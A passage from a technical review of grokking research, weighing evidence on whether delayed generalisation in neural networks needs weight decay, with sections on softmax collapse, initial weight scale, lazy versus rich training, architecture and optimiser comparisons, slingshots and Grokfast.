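Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wanted a minimal example of grokking, partly because studies had not consistently found any clear characteristics beyond the steep, delayed rise in test accuracy. The network has two layers, and each hidden unit squares its input. Gromov trained it with squared error and full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set, and used no weight decay, dropout or momentum.

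With 49% of the table as training data, the network fitted the training pairs first and generalised much later, in a sudden jump. In explanations based on weight decay, large weights have to shrink before a network can generalise. This network's weights instead began to grow when grokking began, so shrinking weights can't be a general requirement.

Gromov also wrote down weights that solve modular addition exactly in the limit of a very wide network. Given the inputs n and m, hidden unit k adds two waves and squares the result:

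[cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)]²

Each unit has its own phases, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, which shift its waves sideways. Squaring the sum multiplies the two waves together, and the product of two cosines contains the cosine of the sum of their angles. The unit's output therefore includes a wave in n + m. For each candidate answer q, the second layer multiplies this output by cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, one of the resulting terms is

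½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p).

Adding these terms over all units identifies the right answer. For p = 5 and k from 0 to 4, the five cosines equal 1 when q is correct, so they sum to 5. When q is off by one, they are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which sum to zero. Squaring also produces unwanted waves, but their phases are random, so they mostly cancel if the network has enough units.

The trained networks came close to this solution, with φ₁ + φ₂ nearly equal to φ₃ in most units under both plain gradient descent and AdamW. Gromov's results refute the claim that grokking requires regularisation, but they do support the claim that regularisation speeds it up. Networks with regularisation or an adaptive optimiser such as AdamW generally grokked in fewer epochs and with less data.

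Grokking without weight decay also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) report seeing it with handwritten digits while the weights were growing, and say that Golechha (2024) observed the same on real-world tasks. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* adds examples from shallow networks trained with squared error.

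### How rounding can stop learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, 2025) best explain the conflict. They argue that many networks without weight decay fail to grok because minimizing cross-entropy makes their outputs so large that rounding errors stop training.

A network produces a score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of the correct answer y is

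p = exp(score of y) / sum of exp(score) over all answers.

Once the network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor. Suppose the correct answer scores 2 and two wrong answers score 0. The correct answer then has a probability of 79% and the loss is 0.24. Doubling the scores raises the probability to 96% and cuts the loss to 0.04, but doesn't change the network's answers on training or held-out examples.

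In a three-layer network with no bias terms and a standard activation function, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by eight. Prieto and colleagues call increasing the scores by scaling up the weights *naïve loss minimisation*. They found that after a network had fitted its training data, its updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights. In the output layer, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean that the directions were identical.

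The growing scores eventually cause a rounding problem. To avoid huge numbers, software usually subtracts the highest score from every score before applying softmax. The correct answer then contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, and a wrong answer that scores 20 points lower contributes exp(−20), or about 0.000000002. The usual 32-bit format has no number between 1 and about 1.0000001, so the computer rounds the sum to 1. The correct answer's computed probability, p, is then exactly 1, so the loss is 0 and the gradient for that answer's score, p − 1, is also 0. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

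More precise formats postpone the collapse. With only two possible answers, it occurs at roughly these gaps between their scores:

| Number format | Gap at which the smaller term vanishes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 |
| 32-bit | 17 |
| 64-bit | 37 |

The scores of wrong answers can still receive tiny gradients after the collapse. To test whether these gradients were enough for learning, Prieto and colleagues removed the correct answers' part of the gradient from epoch 6,000 onwards in a network that was on its way to generalising, and the network stopped improving.

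They then looked for softmax collapse in ordinary training. They trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay, and at every epoch counted how many training examples the collapse affected. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, the collapse came before held-out accuracy had improved at all. With more data, held-out accuracy began to rise, then stalled when the collapse began.

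In runs that differed only in the precision of the softmax calculation, the collapse came later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers, and held-out accuracy rose further. With 16-bit numbers, the collapse came earlier and accuracy ended lower. This effect has a consistent direction, unlike that of the rounding differences in Ootani's experiments. However, the network trained on 40% of the table failed even with 64-bit numbers.

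### Restoring generalisation without weight decay

If softmax collapse is what prevents grokking, a network should grok without weight decay once the collapse is prevented. Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

They call the result StableMax. For scores of 20 and −20, the exponentials differ by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷, so even 64-bit arithmetic loses the smaller one when adding them. The corresponding values of s are 21 and 1/21, which differ by a factor of only 441.

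The network trained on 40% of the addition table had stayed at chance with ordinary softmax, but with StableMax it generalised after a delay, without weight decay. The StableMax network's weights grew substantially throughout, as Gromov's had when grokking began. Its output layer also developed a pattern of a few strong waves, similar to the one Nanda and colleagues had found in networks trained with weight decay.

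Their other method targets the scaling itself. It splits the gradient g into a part that points along the current weights w and a part at right angles to them, and uses only the second part:

g⊥ = g − (w·g / w·w) w.

Prieto and colleagues call this method the orthogonal gradient, or ⊥Grad. It let models generalize without weight decay and without the usual delay after fitting the training data. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On modular addition, ⊥Grad also outperformed the best weight decay setting they tried.

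StableMax is stronger evidence than ⊥Grad that grokking does not need a limit on the weights, because it shows that a network can generalise while its weights grow freely. ⊥Grad takes small steps at right angles to the weights, which barely change their total size, so it restrains weight growth much as weight decay does. The ⊥Grad result still shows that scaling up the weights causes much of the delay.

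The same reasoning may explain why weight decay works and why it works slowly. At first, scaling up the network's scores reduces the training loss by more than it increases the penalty on large weights. The two effects eventually balance, and the network can then reduce its total loss only by changing its weights in other ways, including ways that help it generalise.

It may also explain why Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with L1 regularisation, which pulls every weight toward zero with the same force, whatever its size. Scaling increases large weights by more than small ones, so a constant force may be too weak to keep the large ones from growing. Prieto and colleagues suggest this explanation for deep networks and for transformers with large weights.

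Preventing softmax collapse is not always enough for full generalisation. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct answer slightly below 100%, prevented the collapse, but the network still did not generalise fully. Networks with more than one hidden layer also failed on some tasks when trained without regularisation on squared error, which does not involve softmax. Softmax collapse is therefore a well-supported cause of some failures, but others need a different explanation.

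### Whether the failed runs were too short

Much of the disagreement about weight decay comes from differences in the amount of data, the loss function and the length of training. None of the runs below used weight decay.

| Study | Network | Loss | Share of table | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | Cross-entropy | 50% | Generalised after almost 1,000,000 steps |
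| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Cross-entropy | 30% | Did not generalise |
| Gromov | Two layers, squared activation | Squared error | 49% | Generalised late |
| Prieto and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Cross-entropy | 40% | Did not generalise |
| Prieto and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Cross-entropy with StableMax | 40% | Generalised late |

Nanda and colleagues' standard run lasted 40,000 steps, and the division run would also have looked like a failure if it had stopped then. They also used less data, which usually delays generalisation. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the network would never have generalised.

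However, more steps might not have helped. Once softmax collapse affects all the training examples, the correct answers contribute nothing to the gradient, no matter how long training continues. Networks trained with less data tend to reach this point earlier because they fit their data more easily. This could explain why the transformer trained on 30% of the table failed while the one trained on 50% succeeded, but the two studies also differ in task, depth and batch size.

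Rounding can also stop plain gradient descent by erasing small updates. If an update is a hundred million times smaller than a 32-bit weight, the weight stays the same. Prieto and colleagues saw a growing share of updates vanish like this when they trained a network on 30% of the addition table. Adam largely avoids the problem because it enlarges the steps when gradients are small. But Adam adds a small constant, ε, when it rescales gradients, and an ε that is too large compared with the gradients can halt learning even before softmax collapse.

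It is unclear how the original division run escaped softmax collapse. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots, sudden spikes in the loss that occur with adaptive optimisers, can get a network out of it, but they have not shown that this happens. Alternatively, the larger training set may have delayed the collapse for long enough.

### Hidden regularisation

Networks can generalise without the noise that comes from choosing batches at random. This matters for the claim that weight decay is necessary, because that noise could act as a hidden form of regularisation in networks trained without weight decay. On S5, Power and colleagues found some generalisation with full batches and no added noise when the training set was large. Gromov's run had no such noise either, and it used plain gradient descent, so a special effect of Adam can't explain its result.

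The loss function is a more plausible candidate. Squared error removes the incentive to scale up the outputs indefinitely, and StableMax reduces it because large scores bring smaller gains. Both therefore have part of the effect of weight decay, although neither pulls the weights towards zero, and the weights grew in both cases.

Gradient descent also favours some solutions over others. Prieto and colleagues cite a result by Lyu and Li (2020) for networks in which scaling all the weights scales the outputs. Once such a network has fitted its training data, further training with cross-entropy tends to increase its margins relative to the size of its weights. Weight decay also favours large margins from small weights, so training without it may push a network in a similar direction, but more slowly. Softmax collapse can stop this process early.

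Whether grokking requires regularisation therefore depends on what counts as regularisation. If the term means an added penalty or deliberate noise, Gromov's network is a clear counterexample. If it also includes any bias towards particular solutions that comes from the loss function and the optimiser, all training is regularised, and no experiment could show grokking without it.

Whether a network needs explicit regularisation also depends on how easily it can memorise its data. Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual input, which has a separate position for each number, with a random string of 14 bits per number, which made the training pairs harder to memorise. The network then generalised without weight decay, and its training and test accuracy rose together. The task was still modular addition, so modular addition does not by itself cause the delay or the need for regularisation.

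### Generalisation that does not last

Removing weight decay may also make generalisation less durable. Prakash and Martin trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for 10 million steps. They used AdamW with zero weight decay and multiplied the starting weights by eight. Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about step 100,000 and peaked near step 1,000,000. It then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this late collapse *anti-grokking*.

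It differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues found, because the training set never changed. Softmax collapse is not the cause, since the network was trained with squared error and 64-bit numbers.

A small weight decay of 0.01 prevented most of the drop in test accuracy, which fell slightly after its peak and then stayed close to it. At the learning rate used, the timescale of weight decay is 200,000 steps. The run lasted 50 times that long, so the decay had ample time to take effect. Without decay, the total size of the weights kept growing.

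In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated the digit experiment with starting weights multiplied by four instead of eight. Test accuracy averaged 89% during the grokking phase and 62% afterwards. In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, average test accuracy also fell late in training, from 97% to 68%.

The paper describes these declines as a return to chance, which greatly overstates them. Guessing would score about 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the addition task. The transformer examined most closely still had the waves it had used to add in its outputs after its accuracy had fallen to 60%. The addition result is also weak evidence about weight decay, because the paper's list of settings for that experiment omits the weight decay, optimiser and number of steps.

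Prakash and Martin link the decline to a few extremely large weights. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and look for eigenvalues far larger than a random matrix would produce, which they call *correlation traps*. In the digit network without weight decay, the first layer had an average of 7.5 traps after the collapse. The network with weight decay also had two in that layer at the end of training, although its accuracy had barely fallen, so traps alone do not imply a collapse. At peak accuracy, the 2025 paper reports one trap in each of the first two layers, while the 2026 paper reports none for what seems to be the same experiment.

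Few other studies trained networks long enough to show such a late decline. The runs in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) end by step 50,000, and even the million-step division run was too short to show a decline as late as the one in the first digit experiment. It will remain unclear how common the late decline is until other groups train networks for as long, with and without weight decay.

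## Experiments that change the initial scale of the network

Multiplying a network's starting weights, or its outputs, by a single number can make grokking appear or disappear. Large values lengthen the delay, and small enough values remove it. Researchers have done this on digit and molecule datasets as well as arithmetic. They disagree about why it works. Some think large weights have to shrink before a network can generalise, and others think a large scale keeps the network from changing its internal features.

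### Loss at a fixed weight size

The usual measure of the overall size of a network's weights is their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues trained networks at different fixed norms by rescaling the weights after every step, and plotted the final training and test losses against the norm.

The first experiment trained a small network to imitate another of the same design, using 100 examples. Training loss fell as the norm of its weights rose to about the standard starting value, then stayed near zero at larger norms, giving an L-shaped curve. Test loss was lowest near the standard norm and higher on both sides, giving a U-shaped curve. At large norms, the network could therefore fit its training data and still do badly on new examples.

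They use this mismatch to explain the delay as the time large weights take to shrink. In the imitation task, networks whose initial weights were half the standard size generalised quickly with or without weight decay, while those that started with weights twice the standard size did not generalise without weight decay.

### Producing a delay on other data

On the MNIST digits, a network with standard starting weights shows no delay between fitting the training images and improving on the test images. Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the starting weights several-fold. The network then fitted the training images quickly but improved on the test images much later. The small training set matters because more data widens the range of weight norms at which test error is low, which can remove the delay even when the starting weights are large.

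The effect was weaker on IMDb, a collection of film reviews that the network had to label positive or negative. With 1,000 reviews and starting weights six times the standard size, the network fitted its training data within about 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000, more gradually than on MNIST. The run with standard starting weights showed no delay, but it had no weight decay, while the other run had a weight decay of 1. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

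The experiment on QM9, a database of small molecules, isolates the effect of initial scale. The network learned from 200 examples to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule. With starting weights three times the standard size, test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000, while with standard weights there was no delay. Neither run used weight decay, so something else must have moved the enlarged weights to a solution that generalised. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect of training itself.

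### Removing the delay on arithmetic

Networks grok on arithmetic from standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents the numbers. If the vectors for the p numbers are random, the rest of the network has to learn on the order of p² pairs, which takes large weights. If the vectors lie in order along a line, it has to learn only on the order of p sums, and smaller weights are enough. Standard starting weights are therefore too large for the representation that generalises.

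"Omnigrok: Grokking Beyond Algorithmic Data" tested the effect of weight norm on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, the best-known grokking task. In normal training, the norm rose during memorisation and fell below its starting value as the network generalised. With the norm fixed at 0.8 times the standard starting value throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together, removing nearly all of the delay.

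That experiment changed both the starting norm and the norm during training. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately in a plain two-layer network learning addition modulo 59. Starting with small weights and then training without constraining the norm did not speed up grokking, because the norm drifted back to its usual level. Holding the norm down throughout training did speed up grokking.

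### Lazy and rich training

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* offers a different explanation, in which large weights matter because they make training lazy. During lazy training, the network's output stays close to a linear function of its weights:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Here w₀ denotes the starting weights, and ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly the output for input x responds to a small change in each weight. These responses act as fixed features, and training only changes how the network combines them. In rich training, the features also change. The paper's hypothesis is that a network groks when it first fits its training data using starting features that suit the task badly, and later learns better ones.

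The factor that multiplies the network's output controls how lazy the training is. If the factor is ten times larger, the same small change in the weights changes the output ten times as much. The network can then fit its data with about a tenth of the weight change, which leaves its features almost unchanged.

The main test is a polynomial regression task, simple enough to analyse on paper. The network f and the target y are

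f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²,

y(x) = ½(β · x)².

The network has N hidden units with weight vectors wᵢ, and α is the output scale. The target depends only on the square of the input's component along one direction, β. The value of ε sets the size of the squared term in each unit's output, and so how well the initial features suit the task. The learning rate is divided by α² so that the outputs initially change at the same speed at every scale.

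Under plain gradient descent without weight decay, the network at first relied on the linear part of φ, which is useless for a purely quadratic target, and test loss rose. Later the weight vectors turned towards β and test loss fell. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering α far enough removed the delay. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because the network had to learn better features.

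The same paper also tests this explanation against the one based on weight size. It varies the output scale without changing the starting weights in three earlier setups: *Omnigrok*'s digit and imitation tasks, and the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition. In all three, a small enough output scale eliminated or nearly eliminated the delay, so weight size is only one way to control it. In a two-layer network on the polynomial task, doubling the starting weights had about the same effect as quadrupling the output.

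*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* calls weight decay neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. The polynomial network grokked without it, as did a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, and the weights grew in both cases. For the transformer, lowering the output scale almost removed the delay in a setup that normally groks with weight decay, which is evidence that weight decay is not sufficient. The paper allows that weight decay may amplify grokking, perhaps by pushing networks out of lazy training, but it does not predict how long that transition takes.

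### What the network learns with and without a delay

*Grokking vs. Learning* compares networks that grokked with networks that learned the same task without a long delay. The two groups differed only in a multiplier on their starting weights. A run counted as grokking if the delay was longer than the time the network took to fit its training data.

On addition modulo 113, grokking appeared once the multiplier reached about 0.4, so standard weights were already well above the threshold. The other task used the Ising model, a simple physical model of a magnet. The network classified 16 × 16 grids of spins, each pointing up or down, as coming from the ordered or the disordered phase. Here grokking appeared once the multiplier reached about 3.

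The networks learned mostly the same features either way. On addition, each hidden unit responded mainly to one frequency. On the Ising task, units in the last hidden layer tracked the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree, though three of the grokked seeds had units that tracked the balance of up and down spins instead. Addition networks with small starting weights could have more of their weights removed before accuracy fell, but this advantage disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200.

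Variation between seeds also depended on the task. On the Ising task, one seed persistently failed to grok at large multipliers, and final losses differed by more than 50% between seeds. On addition, every seed reached 100% accuracy, and final losses were within 5% of each other. These figures measure final performance, so they are compatible with the tenfold differences in delay that Manir and Rupa found between seeds.

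During the plateau, the Ising network's features hardly changed and its updates mostly shrank the weights, much as *Omnigrok*'s explanation predicts. The addition network kept improving its features throughout the plateau, so shrinking weights alone do not explain its delay.

The addition result seems to contradict Truong and colleagues, who found that small starting weights made no lasting difference. A likely reason is weight decay, which was 1 in their study and 0.00003 in *Grokking vs. Learning*. Strong decay soon brings the weights to the same norm wherever they started, while weak decay lets the effect of the starting scale persist. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also differ in learning rate, batch size and training fraction.

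### Does generalisation arrive at a fixed norm?

Manir and Rupa propose that networks of a given width generalise when their weights reach a characteristic size. They recorded the root-mean-square weight, roughly the size of a typical weight, when each of six networks grokked on addition modulo 97, using one seed per network.

| Network | Width | Weight decay | Delay in steps | Typical weight at grokking |
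|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, GELU | 256 | 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.0695 |
| Four layers, GELU | 512 | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 |
| Four layers, GELU | 512 | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 |
| Four layers, ReLU | 512 | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 |
| Transformer | 512 | 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer | 512 | 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 |

The five networks of width 512 average 0.0219, but the highest value is 59% above the lowest. Those two values come from transformers with different weight decay, which suggests that decay affects the size at which a network groks. Each has only one seed, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

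The agreement among the other six runs is weaker evidence than it seems that weight size causes grokking. In each run, the weights shrank quickly and then levelled off, and grokking happened near the end of the decline. Any event after the weights level off will happen at about the same weight size, whether or not the size causes it.

Kataria looked at the relative size of the norm instead. In all 14 tracked runs with a clear delay, the norm fell between memorisation and generalisation, to a median of 42% of its value at memorisation. Kataria conjectures that networks generalise when this ratio falls below a threshold between 30% and 50%, but about a quarter of the runs generalised at 54% or more. The speed at which the norm fell predicted when a network would grok, but the norm at memorisation did not.

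Truong and colleagues tested the idea directly by holding the norm fixed. In networks trained freely on addition modulo 59 with a weight decay of 1, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. This looks like a threshold, but its value depended on weight decay, at about 63 with weaker decay and 49 with stronger decay. They then held the norm at four levels from shortly after memorisation, with 16 seeds at each.

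| Norm held at | Share of the usual norm at grokking | Median step of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 85% | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 100% | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 115% | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 130% | 27,925 |

Networks grokked at every norm tested, so they did not need to reach a particular one. Higher norms delayed grokking, and over most of the range, raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value roughly doubled the time to grok. At the highest norm, no seed grokked before step 20,000, and a few still had not when training ended at step 30,000. A shorter experiment would have suggested that a high norm prevents grokking, which is how the same group had interpreted its earlier runs. Some of the large-norm networks with high test loss in *Omnigrok*'s U-shaped curve might also have generalised with more training.

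The link between norm and delay also depends on the architecture. It held in a transformer without LayerNorm but largely disappeared when LayerNorm was added, because LayerNorm rescales the network's internal signals regardless of the size of the weights before it. Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm controls the delay when it sets the scale of the network's output. This fits the lazy-training explanation, in which the output scale also matters.

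### When the norm is the wrong measure

Golwala (2026) reports in *ILDR* that the norm consistently lags the transition, so it would be a poor warning sign. In Truong and colleagues' free runs, the norm was already falling when the networks grokked. Whether the norm leads or lags the transition may therefore depend on which point in its fall a study uses.

A more basic objection is that networks can grok while their norm rises, even with regularisation. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties in a plain network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. One was L1 regularisation, which favours solutions with many zero weights. It had never produced grokking in Nanda and colleagues' transformers, but it did in this network, and the Euclidean norm increased. As with weight decay, a lower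 learning rate or a weaker penalty lengthened the delay.

The weight norm can also shrink without the model generalising. Notsawo and colleagues trained a linear model to recover a list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements than numbers. With large starting weights and weak weight decay, the error on the unknown list dropped abruptly long after the model had fitted the measurements. The model still had the wrong answer, because weight decay had made all the entries smaller without setting most of them to zero, so a late, sudden improvement doesn't prove that a model has generalised. With L1 regularisation and enough measurements, the model recovered the list after a delay.

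### What a tunable delay implies about the task

The length of the delay depends on the starting scale and training setup as well as the task. Addition modulo 113 can show a long delay or almost none, and so can MNIST with 1,000 images. A claim that grokking does not occur on digits, or that it takes 30,000 steps on a certain operation, therefore holds only for a particular scale and setup. Using the standard scale for every task does not make a comparison neutral, because grokking occurs at that scale for some combinations of task and network but not for others.

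The task still matters because it determines how useful the starting features are. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* varies only the correct answers, keeping the inputs and the type of network the same. When the answers closely matched the starting features, the network generalised at once. With a poorer match it grokked, and with a very poor match it did not generalise from the data available. A fair comparison of two tasks would therefore measure the delay before generalisation over a range of starting scales for each.

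## Experiments that swap the architecture, activation or optimiser

Changing a network's architecture, activation function or optimiser can make it generalise many times faster or slower. These differences are hard to attribute to the change itself because each combination works best at its own learning rate and weight decay. On multiplication modulo 97, reported speed-ups from new training methods range from 1.1-fold to 61-fold, mostly because the baselines differ.

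### Transformers and plain networks

Manir and Rupa compared a one-layer transformer with a four-layer plain network, both 512 units wide, on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Both generalised on all five seeds. The mean delay was 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the plain network, a ratio of 1.11. When they gave each network the weight decay that worked best for it in their sweeps, the ratio rose to 1.90. An earlier attempt with inconsistent settings had given 2.18.

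They treat 1.90 as the definitive ratio and say the first ratio was small because the transformer's decay had been too weak. This is backwards, because handicapping the transformer, which was the slower network, would make the gap look larger. The transformer's mean was the same at both decay strengths. The ratio rose because the plain network's mean fell to 26,800 steps.

Neither ratio is clearly different from 1. In the first comparison, the transformer's median delay was 42,000 steps, slightly shorter than the plain network's 44,000. In the second, the difference between the means was only about 1.4 times its standard error. Multiplication modulo 97 gave a ratio of 1.42, again with five seeds per architecture and much overlap between their delays. In all three comparisons, the standard deviation of the transformer's delays was four to six times the plain network's.

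Manir and Rupa call the settings matched, but they trained the transformer with AdamW and the plain network with SGD with momentum, so even a reliable gap between the two could come from the optimiser. They acknowledge that separating the effects of architecture and optimisation remains an open problem.

The two networks also handle input order differently. The plain network always gives the same output for (a, b) and (b, a), whereas the transformer receives position vectors and has to learn that order does not matter. The same 20% of the table therefore covers a larger share of the distinct cases the plain network has to learn, which alone could explain a shorter delay.

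### Depth and activation functions

The evidence that deeper networks need stabilising components to grok is also weak. Manir and Rupa draw this conclusion after finding that a four-layer plain network of width 256 failed with all five seeds, while an eight-layer network with LayerNorm and residual connections succeeded with three of five. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output so signals can bypass it. The eight-layer network was also twice as wide, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these components.

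But the four-layer network in their architecture comparison had neither component, and it generalised with every seed. It was 512 units wide, and they trained it with three times the narrow network's learning rate and a quarter of its weight decay. The weaker decay is the most likely reason it succeeded, because it could not fit its training data when they raised the decay to 0.002, the value they used for the narrow network.

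The paper says in one place that the narrow network failed because it got stuck in a memorised solution, and in another that weight decay stopped it from memorising at all. These explanations are incompatible, and the results table supports the second, since it gives no step at which the narrow network fitted its training data. Depth may still reduce how much weight decay a network can tolerate, because a two-layer network of the same width tolerated a weight decay of 0.002.

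Manir and Rupa also tested three activation functions in four-layer networks. ReLU turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and tanh maps every input to a value between −1 and 1. The table shows how many of five seeds generalised within 400,000 steps and the mean delay of those that did.

| Task and setting | GELU | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
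| Addition, width 256, decay 0.002 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5; 266,000 | 3 of 5; 242,667 |
| Addition, width 512, decay 0.0005 | 5 of 5; 45,600 | 5 of 5; 196,800 | 2 of 5; 188,000 |
| Multiplication, width 512, decay 0.001 | 5 of 5; 24,400 | 5 of 5; 93,200 | 3 of 5; 102,667 |

GELU was the worst choice in the narrow network but the best in the wide one, where it was 4.3 times as fast as ReLU on addition and 3.8 times as fast on multiplication. The paper also gives a ratio of 6.9 from single runs, but that compares GELU at a decay of 0.001 with ReLU at 0.0005. With both at 0.0005, the ratio is 3.3.

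GELU therefore again has a three- to fourfold advantage in the wide network. However, Manir and Rupa swept weight decay only with GELU, so ReLU and tanh may have been far from their best settings.

### Whether different networks learn the same waves

Networks that differ this much in speed may still learn similar representations. Manir and Rupa split the number vectors of three trained networks into waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done with their transformer's outputs. They then measured the share of the total energy in the five strongest frequencies. There are 49 possible frequencies modulo 97, so an even spread would put about 10% in any five.

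| Network | Energy in the five strongest frequencies |
|---|---|
| Plain network with GELU | 74.7% |
| Plain network with ReLU | 75.6% |
| Transformer | 98.5% |

All three networks therefore represented the numbers mostly with a few waves, although they used different frequencies. Manir and Rupa suggest that the transformer's attention mechanism, which controls how information moves between positions, produces the higher concentration. The evidence is thin, because each network had only one seed and the optimisers differed. One of the transformer's five frequencies is also zero, which gives every number the same value and so can't help tell them apart.

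The optimiser can change the frequency spectrum even when the architecture stays the same. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. With AdamW alone, the number vectors concentrated on a limited set of frequencies. When Muon, a newer optimiser, replaced AdamW for the matrices inside the network, the number vectors spread almost evenly across frequencies, even though AdamW still trained them.

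Wang concludes that Muon finds a different kind of solution, but an even spread across frequencies does not rule out the wave method. The measure averages over all the vectors, so the spread would also look even if each unit used one frequency and the units together covered every frequency, as they do in Gromov's exact solution.

Another possibility is that the vectors stayed close to random. To exclude this, Wang measured how far they had moved from their starting values. With both optimisers, the distance was about equal to their starting size. But vectors that kept their random directions and shrank almost to zero would have moved about as far.

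Ootani found that a transformer only 16 units wide could generalise without the usual concentration of its number vectors on particular frequencies. Across 42 networks for each of the moduli 7 and 10, this concentration had almost no correlation with held-out accuracy. The more accurate networks had more periodic outputs, but this is partly true by definition, because the correct answers to modular addition are periodic.

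This is a useful counterexample to the idea that every network that generalises must arrange its numbers on circles, but it is a weak test of what larger networks do. With modulus 7 there are only three frequencies besides zero, so a concentrated spectrum is hard to distinguish from an even one. The correlations are also imprecise, because nearly all the networks succeeded at modulus 7 and nearly all failed at modulus 10.

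### Slingshots

Adam can produce a repeating instability late in training. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found it in a two-layer transformer learning modular division, with a setup close to the original one and no weight decay. The network fitted its training data at about step 300, and held-out accuracy began to improve after step 100,000.

In each cycle, the weights of the last layer first grew quickly while the features feeding into it hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong again, and the features changed rapidly. The last layer stopped growing for a while before the next cycle. Held-out accuracy often jumped around these spikes. Thilak and colleagues call each cycle a slingshot, and report that without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost exclusively when slingshots began.

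They saw slingshots with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, all of which rescale each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. They saw none with SGD, with or without momentum, or with Adagrad, whose rescaling uses the whole history of gradients. A simplified version of Adam's update shows why rescaling can cause trouble:

step = −α × g / (|g| + ε),

where g is the gradient, α the learning rate and ε a small constant. If ε is 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 10⁻⁶ still produces a step of almost the full size α. The network can therefore keep taking large steps after the training loss is close to zero.

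For a bowl-shaped loss, this update is sure to settle at the bottom only if the curvature is below 2ε/α, which is 0.00002 when ε = 10⁻⁸ and α = 0.001. Ordinary gradient descent with the same learning rate settles if the curvature is below 2,000. Thilak and colleagues suggest that the weights grow until the loss surface is too sharply curved, which pushes the weights into a different region. Measured curvature did peak at the spikes, but the researchers say they have no satisfactory theory of the cause.

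Raising ε made slingshots rarer and grokking later. With ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. A larger ε also shrinks every step once gradients are small, so these runs do not isolate the effect of slingshots. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ gives half a full step when ε is 10⁻⁸ and a thousandth of one when ε is 10⁻⁵. The network may have failed to generalise because its weights had almost stopped changing. Some other runs had slingshots but did not grok, so slingshots are not sufficient for grokking.

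Slingshots are not necessary for grokking. Thilak and colleagues reached similar accuracy much sooner by adding well-chosen weight decay, with no clear slingshot. Normalising the last layer's weights and inputs also gave similar accuracy and stable training. Gromov later trained a network with plain gradient descent that grokked without slingshots.

Manir and Rupa nevertheless attribute their transformer's variable delays to slingshots. They trained it with strong weight decay, which makes this explanation doubtful, and they report neither loss spikes nor growth of the last layer.

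The number of training steps matters when an experiment removes these sources of instability. Suppose a network trains on modular addition with full batches, a low learning rate, 64-bit loss calculations and no weight decay, and has not generalised after 30,000 steps. Avoiding grokking could mean never generalising or generalising without a delay, and a run that short establishes neither. If smaller batches lead to generalisation within 30,000 steps, they speed it up, but the full-batch network might still generalise later.

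### Amplifying slow gradients

Other researchers have changed the optimiser specifically to shorten the delay. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, start from the idea that quickly changing parts of the gradient lead to memorisation and slowly changing parts lead to generalisation. Their method adds a multiple of the recent average gradient to the current one:

new gradient = current gradient + k × average of the last w gradients.

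With k = 5, the constant part of the gradient becomes six times as large, while the part that keeps changing sign mostly cancels out of the average.

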